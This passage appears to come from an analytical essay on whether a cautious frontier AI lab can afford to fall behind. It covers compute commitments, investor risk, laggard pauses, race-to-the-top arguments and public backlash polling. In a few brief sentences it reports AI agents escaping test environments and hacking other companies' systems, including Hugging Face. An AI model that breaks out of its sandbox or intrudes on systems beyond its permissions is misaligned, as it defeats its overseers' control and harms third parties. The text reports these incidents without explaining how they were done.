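While people still do a fifth of the work, an AI that is twice as good gives the leader only a modest advantage, which a follower could offset by copying. If people do almost none of the work, the leader gets further ahead. So a lab might recover easily from a delay in 2026 but not from the same delay in 2029, if people do much less of the work by then. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published the real share of work that people do at a frontier lab.

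Copying may also become harder. Much of the advantage of following close behind, which ChinaTalk calls drafting, relies on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. Followers also cannot distil a leader's best model if the leader uses it only internally. A cautious American lab would probably not distil a rival's model against the rival's terms anyway, so it would have to rely on published research, new hires and the knowledge that something is possible.

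The steps that involve money take years, while a takeoff might last only months. In a short takeoff, a cautious lab could become marginal while still rich, simply because its rival's AI was doing better research.

### What a lab can still influence from behind

A lab that falls behind loses some kinds of influence much sooner than others. It first loses its influence over the most capable model, and nothing makes up for that if the first lab to build superintelligence will determine most of what happens afterward.

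A cautious lab that falls behind can still do some useful safety research, because rivals can use the methods it develops. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said his company had invested from early on in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and had published all of that work so that others could use it. But a lab that is behind can't study a danger that appears only in the newest models unless their owner gives it access. Amodei's own proposal would partly fix this by giving employee-like access to outside evaluators such as METR, which builds no frontier models. The more widely labs adopt it, the weaker the argument that safety researchers need to work for the leading lab.

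At least once, a lab that was behind has published a safety standard and its competitors have followed. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, in September 2023, when GPT-4 still led the Epoch index. Amodei told the Council that the other companies all followed within a few months. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, a little more slowly than he remembers. It is less clear how much Anthropic influenced them, because the British government had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

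A lab doesn't need to be first to have a voice in policy, either. Six companies signed the White House accord, though Alberto counts only two as dominant. But the accord was voluntary, so governments had little reason to be selective about who signed it. If one lab had a system that could take over computer networks or design weapons, officials would spend most of their time with that lab.

Recruiting probably suffers most gradually as a lab falls behind. A lab in second place may hardly notice the effect, but one much further back would have to persuade people who care about safety that they can do more good there than at the lab whose models worry them.

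### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic argues that staying in front not only gives it influence but also lets it make the whole industry safer. Besides the competition for recruits, Amodei describes two ways a careful lab can do this. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and the public and governments can use its detailed analyses of risk to oversee every company better. He insists that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

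The scaling policy of 2023 is an example of this working for a lab behind its competitors, though Amodei thinks it works less powerfully from that position. An example with the lab in the lead came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, as Alberto recounts. The response was much quicker than in 2023, as we would expect if Amodei is right. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, which gave Altman his own reasons to invite inspectors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much Anthropic's position contributed.

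The pauses that summer are even harder to credit to a careful leader. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. OpenAI paused first, stopping some training for two weeks in August after its own accident. A shared scare explains the pauses at least as well as Anthropic's good example does.

Critics argue that racing to the top also speeds up the race on capabilities, which leaves the world worse off if the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate. They also argue that a lab that depends on investors and ambitious researchers will resist any limit that substantially slows it down. Amodei's essays count against this second objection, because he asked for a slower pace while his company was preparing to sell shares. But he still opposes a full pause, so critics could say he supports only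 the limits his business can withstand.

One more competitor speeds up the others less when there are already many. In early 2023 OpenAI had few close rivals, and a second strong lab may well have made it release products sooner. When several labs are within weeks of each other, removing one would ease the pressure on the rest only slightly. Releasing a product three months early also does not bring AGI three months closer, because most of the research would have gone on anyway.

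A crowded field also shrinks the benefit of Anthropic taking part. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the case for continuing with an 80% chance of a good outcome if the careful lab gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. Suppose the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of being first. Its participation then raises the overall odds by a third of 20 points, or about 7. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the odds by more than 7 points whoever gets there first, the world would be better off without it in the race. Dearnaley's numbers are only an example, and nobody has measured the effect of hurry, but a careful lab that may not be first adds less than the full gap between 80% and 60%.

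*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that a plan to automate AI research carefully makes sense only if the careful lab expects to gain a lead it can use for safety work, and that a large lead looks very unlikely with so many others racing in the same direction. Past leads have lasted seven weeks, which supports this doubt.

The evidence so far suggests that a lab needs to be near the front to influence the industry, but hasn't needed to be first. A close second has most of the influence and accelerates AI progress somewhat less. The argument for being first is much stronger if leads are about to compound, because the second-place lab would then not stay close for long.

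### Labs that held back or fell behind

In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude but delayed its release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the race began anyway. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had arguably given up the chance to have the "ChatGPT moment" itself, with real commercial consequences.

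Claude went on sale in March 2023, and within a year Claude 3 Opus was leading the Epoch index, about 15 months after the launch of ChatGPT. Anthropic never caught up with ChatGPT among the general public, but it went on to earn its money from coding and agents, where ChatGPT's fame mattered less. This is encouraging for cautious labs, with the large reservation that Anthropic delayed only the release. Its researchers kept working, so the company was never six months behind in what it knew how to build.

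Google held back for longer. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the general public, partly because it feared false or offensive answers. After ChatGPT appeared, Google rushed to release its own chatbot and merged its two AI research groups. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, compared with about 150 for both OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google was competitive before then, but it took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to gain a clear lead. It also had advertising profits and its own AI chips throughout, so it was never at risk of losing compute through lost revenue.

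Meta fell behind even though it wasn't cautious. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. The company then replaced much of its AI leadership, created Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered some researchers pay reportedly worth more than $100 million. By November 2026 its models were again ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware, though behind Anthropic's. Meta took about 19 months to recover to the middle of the field, and very few companies could have afforded to do the same.

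Safe Superintelligence shows that a lab can raise money for a while without customers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 with a plan to build safe superintelligence before selling anything. Investors valued it at $32 billion the following April, although it had no product. But it lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta that summer. It also released no model in its first year and a half, so outsiders could not tell whether it was near the frontier, and other labs had few of its practices to copy.

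Most of these labs were unusually rich or had famous founders, which makes recovery look easier than it is. Inflection AI is an example of what the chain does to an independent lab with ordinary finances when nothing interrupts it. The company had neither Google's profits nor a large base of paying customers. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and built a model that came close to GPT-4, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.

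Even the successful recoveries were slow compared with the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, in which takeoff lasts 9 to 18 months. Anthropic's 15 months would take up most or all of that time, and Google's three years would end long after it. A follower might recover faster once AI does the research, since it would have AI researchers too. But that depends on how good its own models are or whether the leader will sell it better ones, and a leader with a decisive advantage has little reason to. The same forecasters think takeoff could last several years, in which case even a recovery as slow as Google's could be in time.

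### Whether a laggard can help by pausing

A lab that has already fallen behind may still reduce the danger by stopping. The argument is that a leader under pressure from a rival will cut corners on safety, while a follower with no real chance of winning gains nothing by chasing the leader and shares in any catastrophe. If the follower stops, and the leader can see that it has stopped, the leader can slow down and take more care.

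For this to work, the follower has to believe that it cannot win, that second place is worth little, and that victory for the leader would be much better than a catastrophe. The leader has to notice the pause, trust it, and be able to respond if the follower starts again. It also has to care enough about the risk to use the extra time on safety. When labs trade places every few weeks, hardly any of them will believe that they cannot win.

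The benefit of the second lab pausing also depends on how far behind the third lab is. Suppose the second lab is two months behind the leader and the third is three months behind. If the second lab stops, the leader's lead grows by only one month. If the third lab is six months behind, the lead grows by four. A pause therefore helps most when two labs are far ahead of the rest, which is how Alberto describes the autumn of 2026. But in that situation the second lab also has the most to give up, because its chance of winning is best.

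Even if every American follower stopped, the leader would have only its lead over the nearest Chinese lab to use for extra care. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei making the same point about American labs slowing down together. Qian then asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. A leader without an answer may hold on to any lead it gains from a follower's sacrifice instead of using it to take more care.

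Verification is also a problem because outsiders could not even confirm that Anthropic had moved its own pretraining run. A follower would probably need to let in evaluators the leader trusts, or visibly hand over some of its compute. A few extra months may also change little if alignment needs years of work, or if AI research speeds up so abruptly that nobody knows who is ahead.

A lab that is already marginal would lose little by pausing because it has little influence left, although it might do more good by making its researchers and compute available to a careful leader. A lab in close second place would give up much more by pausing, and it would have to trust its main rival to use the time well.

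## What slow uptake would do to a lab that bought for fast growth

A lab can also lose its place at the frontier by running out of money. This risk is greatest if capability advances quickly but uptake is slow, an outcome with a 30% chance in the illustrative table. The lab would then have predicted the technology correctly but be unable to pay for the compute it had ordered.

### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

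It takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a lab has to decide now how much compute it will pay for in 2028. Its revenue then will depend on how quickly customers adopt models that do not exist yet. Amodei called this a "cone of uncertainty" at a conference in December 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). A lab that buys too little cannot serve all its customers, and one that buys too much may go bankrupt.

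Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $50 billion and sets its compute spending at 60% of the revenue it expects. If it expects revenue to triple to $150 billion, it orders $90 billion of compute. If it expects only $75 billion, it orders $45 billion. The table shows what it has left after paying for compute, but before salaries and other costs.

| Compute ordered | Demand reaches $75 billion | Demand reaches $150 billion |
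|---|---|---|
| **$45 billion** | Sells $75 billion and has $30 billion left | Sells $75 billion, has $30 billion left and forgoes half its possible sales |
| **$90 billion** | Sells $75 billion and is $15 billion short | Sells $150 billion and has $60 billion left |

The large order leaves the lab $30 billion better off than the small one if demand is high, and $45 billion worse off if demand is low. On these numbers, the large order does better on average only if the chance of demand tripling is above 60%, even assuming that running out of money does no further harm.

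A lab that ordered too much cannot pay its suppliers out of its income, and if the contract runs for several years, it owes another $90 billion the next year. Ordering too little is easier to correct, because the lab is still profitable and can order more the next year.

Whether the lab then fails depends on its savings and its investors' patience. With $50 billion in the bank, it could cover the shortfall for about three years. If revenue grew 50% in the second year, to about $112 billion, it could pay the bill from revenue alone. So a lab with enough cash can survive buying a year too early, but not if it has overestimated the size of the market.

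The example also leaves out research, which uses the same chips that serve customers. In February 2026 Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a simplified model in which a lab uses half its compute for training and half for customers. If demand is higher than expected, customers use chips meant for research, and the lab makes more profit. If demand is lower, the lab loses money but has plenty of chips for research. The cautious lab in the example could therefore serve some of the extra customers by doing less research, at the risk of a weaker next model. The lab that bought too much could at least use its spare chips to train a better model.

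Patel used this to argue for buying more. If AI is about to match Nobel Prize winners, he said, a lab can put it to work on AI research even if no customer wants it. Amodei answered that research compute has diminishing returns, and asked whether $1 trillion a year would help a lab much more than $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending the trillion. A rough estimate is that each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to a lead, so the extra spending would add about half a year. In a slow market, that is too little to justify the risk of bankruptcy. But if takeoff lasts 9 to 18 months, an extra half year could decide which lab wins before most of the bills are due.

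### Anthropic's forecasts and its commitments

Amodei told Patel that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two, or conceivably five. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. Two more years at that rate of growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute for that date and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

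This overstates how fragile a lab has to be, because it assumes that the lab spends all its expected revenue on compute. If the lab had spent only 60%, it would have ordered $600 billion of compute and survived. But if revenue had grown fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would have reached only $250 billion, and even the $600 billion order would have ruined the lab.

At the December conference, Amodei said Anthropic tried to buy only as much compute as it could pay for in a 10th-percentile scenario, one with a one-in-ten chance of something worse. He accused some unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or betting everything on optimistic forecasts. Many people took him to mean OpenAI, whose finance chief had recently suggested that the US government "backstop" its infrastructure loans and then retracted the idea (Storyboard18, 2025). A backstop would have moved part of the cost of overbuying from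 investors to taxpayers.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced partnerships in 2025 for more than 30 gigawatts of compute, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten. Amodei estimates that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so 30 would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. But announced deals are not always firm. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and by February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

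Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), roughly tripling in three months. The company ran short of compute and rented some from Musk.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 30 September the company had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. That date was less than three weeks after Amodei's essay calling for slower progress. A lab can train models more slowly and still need chips to serve its customers, so the spending is compatible with the essay. But a lab that delays training must keep paying for its chips, so a large order makes a long delay more expensive.

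The total is less alarming when spread over time. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and some commitments run as late as 2045. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. To keep the coming year's bill to 60% of revenue, it would need about $117 billion in revenue. Growth of 20% a quarter would bring in nearly that much, and revenue grew by 47% last quarter.

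Compute will be harder to pay for in later years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. For that to be 60% of revenue, Anthropic would have to bring in about $172 billion a year, two and a half times its current revenue.

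Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, its contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Reuters found that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

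Anthropic's cash protects it. The company had about $132 billion in September and raised roughly another $100 billion when it listed its shares in November. If its revenue stalled at $68 billion a year while its five largest deals cost $103 billion a year and everything else cost $25 billion, it would lose $60 billion a year and could keep going for nearly four years. So it could probably survive a long plateau, which would give it time to renegotiate the deals, but probably not a steep fall in revenue.

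### What it cost Anthropic to buy too little

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute bought under multi-year contracts. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand had exceeded supply, so it bought $5 billion of capacity at short notice.

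This does look like a cost of having bought too little, but a modest one. The quarter's costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A better measure is its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out such charges and fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive compute. On revenue of $17 billion, that drop is worth about $700 million. In the worked example, by contrast, the lab that bought too much was short by 20% of its revenue.

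The accounts do not capture everything, however. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* raises the question of whether a shortage of capacity led Anthropic to make its coding tool worse, restrict cheap plans and ban some corporate accounts. The evidence is circumstantial, but each step would have saved compute. Some developers who left may not return. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, has risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

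Anthropic could also make up its shortfall only because another company had spare chips. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents Anthropic capacity for about $3.1 billion a month. A lab cannot count on its rivals to overbuy, and if every lab had bought cautiously, there would have been less capacity to rent, at a higher price.

Even so, a lab that buys too little compute pays extra for short-term capacity when demand is strong and it can best afford to, while a lab that buys too much pays for idle compute when customers are scarce and investors are nervous.

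Some observers think Anthropic may soon have too much compute. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, infers from the quarterly totals that sales barely grew between July and September. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearly saturated. Companies have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI, and Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, have pushed staff towards in-house tools. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

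In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slower growth to more temporary causes: users disliked several of Anthropic's summer models, and OpenAI's were good. He expects growth to recover with Opus 5.5. Anthropic rented more chips at a premium, so its capacity was probably tight for at least part of the quarter. But this is weak evidence about 2028, when much more of the capacity it has ordered will be running.

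### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors had begun to worry that the whole industry was overbuying. They doubted that AI spending would pay off and that companies could keep financing it. By 19 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq was more than 11% below its early October level, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Companies that had borrowed to build data centres were especially exposed. Blodget describes how shares in CoreWeave and similar firms collapsed after they had borrowed tens of billions of dollars, assuming that demand for AI compute would keep growing very fast. Rising interest rates made that debt more expensive just as Anthropic's growth slowed.

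Anthropic's own share sale went well, although some investors had cut their estimate of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing its finances. It sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher on their first day. Together with a private sale, the offering was the largest in history. A lab with fast-growing sales could evidently still raise a huge sum in a falling market, but this would be much harder in a real slump, when its sales would be falling too.

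A fall in share prices can also hurt a lab through its suppliers. Anthropic warned that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and that, without it, they might deliver capacity late, charge more or fail to deliver at all, according to Shetti and Basil in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that one company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If lenders lost confidence, a lab could run short of compute even if it had ordered plenty.

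### Who would survive a slump

Large companies with other businesses have the best chance of surviving slow uptake. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. These sums are larger than what Anthropic has to pay in the coming year, but the three companies would still earn money from retail, cloud computing and advertising if demand for AI disappointed.

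Slow uptake would also hurt Google and Amazon. At the listing price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $149 billion and Amazon's about $159 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion with each of them. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a large customer and much of its investment, but would probably gain some of Anthropic's users. Even Google wanted outside money for its expansion and planned to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

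A lab that sells little except AI depends more on investors. If its shares are listed, it can raise money at short notice by selling more of them, though at a low price in a slump. Anthropic now has this option, and OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. Debt would be costlier, since Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade. SpaceX also has its rocket and satellite businesses, and it raised $75 billion when it listed in June. But from early 2027 Anthropic can end its contract for SpaceX's chips with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would then have to find another tenant for them.

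Apple has mostly stayed out of the AI race. Its capital spending in the 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, less than a tenth of what Alphabet planned for 2026. It trains some models of its own, but they were too weak for the assistant it had promised. In 2025 it delayed an improved version of Siri, but people kept buying iPhones. In January 2026 it announced that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year.

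If AI demand slumped, Apple would have almost no idle compute to pay for and could probably license models more cheaply. This strategy works because Apple makes its money from devices and several labs compete to supply it with models. Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy it without becoming a different kind of company. Apple has also accepted being a marginal lab. If progress is fast and one lab pulls far ahead, that lab could raise its price or keep its best model for itself.

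### Cheap compute and safety work after a slump

A slump could also help a cautious lab that has saved its money, because bankrupt rivals and data-centre companies would sell their compute cheaply. Something similar happened after the dot-com crash. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre-optic network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought over 60% of it for $250 million.

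Chips are a worse bargain than cables, though. They keep working for years but lose value as faster and cheaper ones arrive, so a lab that waited for a crash might end up with outdated hardware. The buildings and power connections would hold their value better. Cheap compute would also come too late if another lab had gained a decisive lead.

An independent lab would also find it hard to have spare cash in a crash. Investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic by June 2026, largely because it was growing fast, and would have given less to a lab that chose to grow slowly. Anthropic still had most of that money, but its commitments at the end of September were nearly seven times its cash, and would still be about four times its cash after adding the money from November's share sale. Google and Apple are better placed to buy in a crash because they earn their cash from other businesses.

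The effect on safety work is uncertain. In Amodei's model, weak demand frees chips that the lab has already paid for, and safety researchers could use some of them. Rapid growth can also leave those researchers short of compute. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023, but when the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he said it had sometimes struggled to get enough. A slump would threaten safety jobs and testing time more than compute, because a lab that needed revenue quickly would be tempted to lay off people who brought in none and to shorten the tests before a release.

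Anthropic has some protection against shareholders who might demand this. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its mission against their financial interests, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That protection doesn't extend to creditors, who could push for a sale of the company or its models if Anthropic defaulted. The buyer might have very different ideas about safety.

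## Whether public backlash rewards restraint

Slow uptake hurts a fast lab financially, while backlash could hurt it through voters, regulators and courts. A cautious lab may hope to escape that harm or even gain from it, but the hope is justified only if the backlash is strong enough to limit what labs can do and spares careful labs. There is good evidence that the backlash is strong, at least against data centres, but much less evidence that it spares any lab.

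### How strong the backlash is

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans called AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026, 57% said AI was bad for society, two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

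Few of these people want AI to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, in which most wanted slower development but also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In the ABC poll, half said AI was good for them personally. Opinion may have softened that autumn. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. One month's change could be noise, but it came while the labs' own leaders were warning of disaster.

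Public opinion starts to constrain a lab when it becomes law. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided on local measures to restrict data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that CNBC counted 41 measures and that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives a count of 45. Some measures banned construction, while others imposed a temporary moratorium, capped energy use or required public approval for each project. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

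Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided against the data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). A campaign group estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so opposition in these places was already organised. But 77% is close to the 72% in the national poll, which suggests that other towns would vote much the same way.

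Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", as FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) recounts. It is hard to say how many votes the issue moved. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But people tend to call an issue important when a pollster names it, and when Wisconsin voters compared several issues before the election, they ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

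So far these votes make compute more expensive and slower to build without limiting the total, since developers can move to another town or state. About a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030 is planned in Texas, so a moratorium there would be much more serious, though the new governor would probably need the legislature's help to impose one. Restrictions on new sites also make existing ones more valuable, which benefits labs that secured their compute early. This part of the backlash may therefore reward the fast strategy.

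Schools and states have acted too. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

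None of these three state laws limits how fast a lab may develop its models. They help a careful lab a little by requiring its rivals to take precautions it already takes. Anthropic, for example, has published a safety framework since 2023. Stronger federal law is more likely now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

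### Bills, jobs and catastrophe

People distrust AI for different reasons, and a lab can address only some of them by slowing down. The ABC poll covered several possible results of AI's growth. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what a single lab could do about each.

| Possible result | Share who see a high risk | What one lab could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Hold back or restrict models that are good at hacking |
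| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Very little |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | Change how its products work |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | Very little |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | Slow its research until it can control its models |

A lab that slows its research to avoid losing control of AI is mainly addressing the danger that the fewest people rate as high. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also finds that misinformation, job losses and data privacy worry more people than threats to civilisation do. But a lab can reduce the risk of hacking, the most common worry in the ABC poll, by restricting a dangerous model. Voters might understand that kind of restraint more easily than a delayed training run.

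Anger at data centres is mostly about electricity, water and pollution. In May 2026 the consultancy Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters about the industry. Half named environmental costs such as electricity or water, and a third said they would oppose a nearby project whatever its details, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). A lab can respond by paying for its own power supply and using less water. Delaying a model doesn't help the neighbours if the lab still builds the same data centres.

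Honesty about job losses can increase public backlash against a lab. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults to record spoken answers to open questions about AI between 23 March and 3 April 2026. One question quoted a warning from Amodei, an AI executive, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers (*Americans on AI, in their own words*, 2026). Axios (2026) also lists executives' predictions about jobs among the causes of public unease.

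Concern about bills and concern about catastrophe may still be connected. Engagious, a research firm, tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. The message that worked with all the groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophes (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The tests show which arguments can persuade people, but not what worries them unprompted.

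The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, tested whether safety rules would reduce opposition to data centres. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). But the safeguards included worker protections and transparency as well as limits on extreme risks, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A lab also can't make such safeguards mandatory by itself.

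### Whether people can tell the labs apart

A careful lab can earn public credit only if people know which lab it is, and most do not. Most people in the Slingshot survey had little to say about particular companies. When Veleonis asked which of eight technology companies people most trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with 10%. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude.

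The heads of the labs are all unpopular, and polls disagree about whether Amodei is less unpopular than the others. In the Veleonis survey, negative opinions of him exceeded positive ones by 33 points, compared with 51 for Altman. But in a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about whom they trusted to handle AI responsibly, about 75% distrusted Amodei and about 70% distrusted Altman, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Amodei calls the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. He doubts that publicity can repair it, as Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports.

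Among people who know Anthropic, its reputation is much better. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies, and in 2026 it put Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic almost equally, whereas their scores for OpenAI differed by 12 points. Only people at least somewhat familiar with a company rated it, and The Harris Poll (2026) collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, while Anthropic was getting favourable attention for defying the Pentagon. The result is a good sign for Anthropic's sales to informed customers but weaker evidence of what voters think, since half of them may not know the company exists.

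People can be more specific about whom they blame than whom they praise. When Slingshot asked about an incident in which Grok, xAI's model, produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children, many people blamed Musk personally. Morning Consult found that xAI lost the most trust of ten leading AI brands over the year, with a net fall of 5.5 points. Yet six other brands also lost trust, and the only one with a notable gain was Google's Gemini, which is not known for restraint.

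A lab that justifies restraint by predicting disaster also risks its credibility if the disaster does not come. If progress is slow, by late 2027 people may see Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet as a false alarm, and they may be less willing to listen when the danger is real. But AI will probably keep improving and causing accidents even then, so the warnings may seem early rather than foolish. A lab can limit this risk by saying how uncertain its dates are.

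### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators and plaintiffs have so far treated careful and less careful labs similarly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission also planned to investigate the two labs, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

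A lab that calls for restraint can be sued both for developing AI too fast and for proposing to slow down. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued the same companies and Meta to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the non-profits cite company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity, so the leaders' candour about risk is now being used as evidence against their companies.

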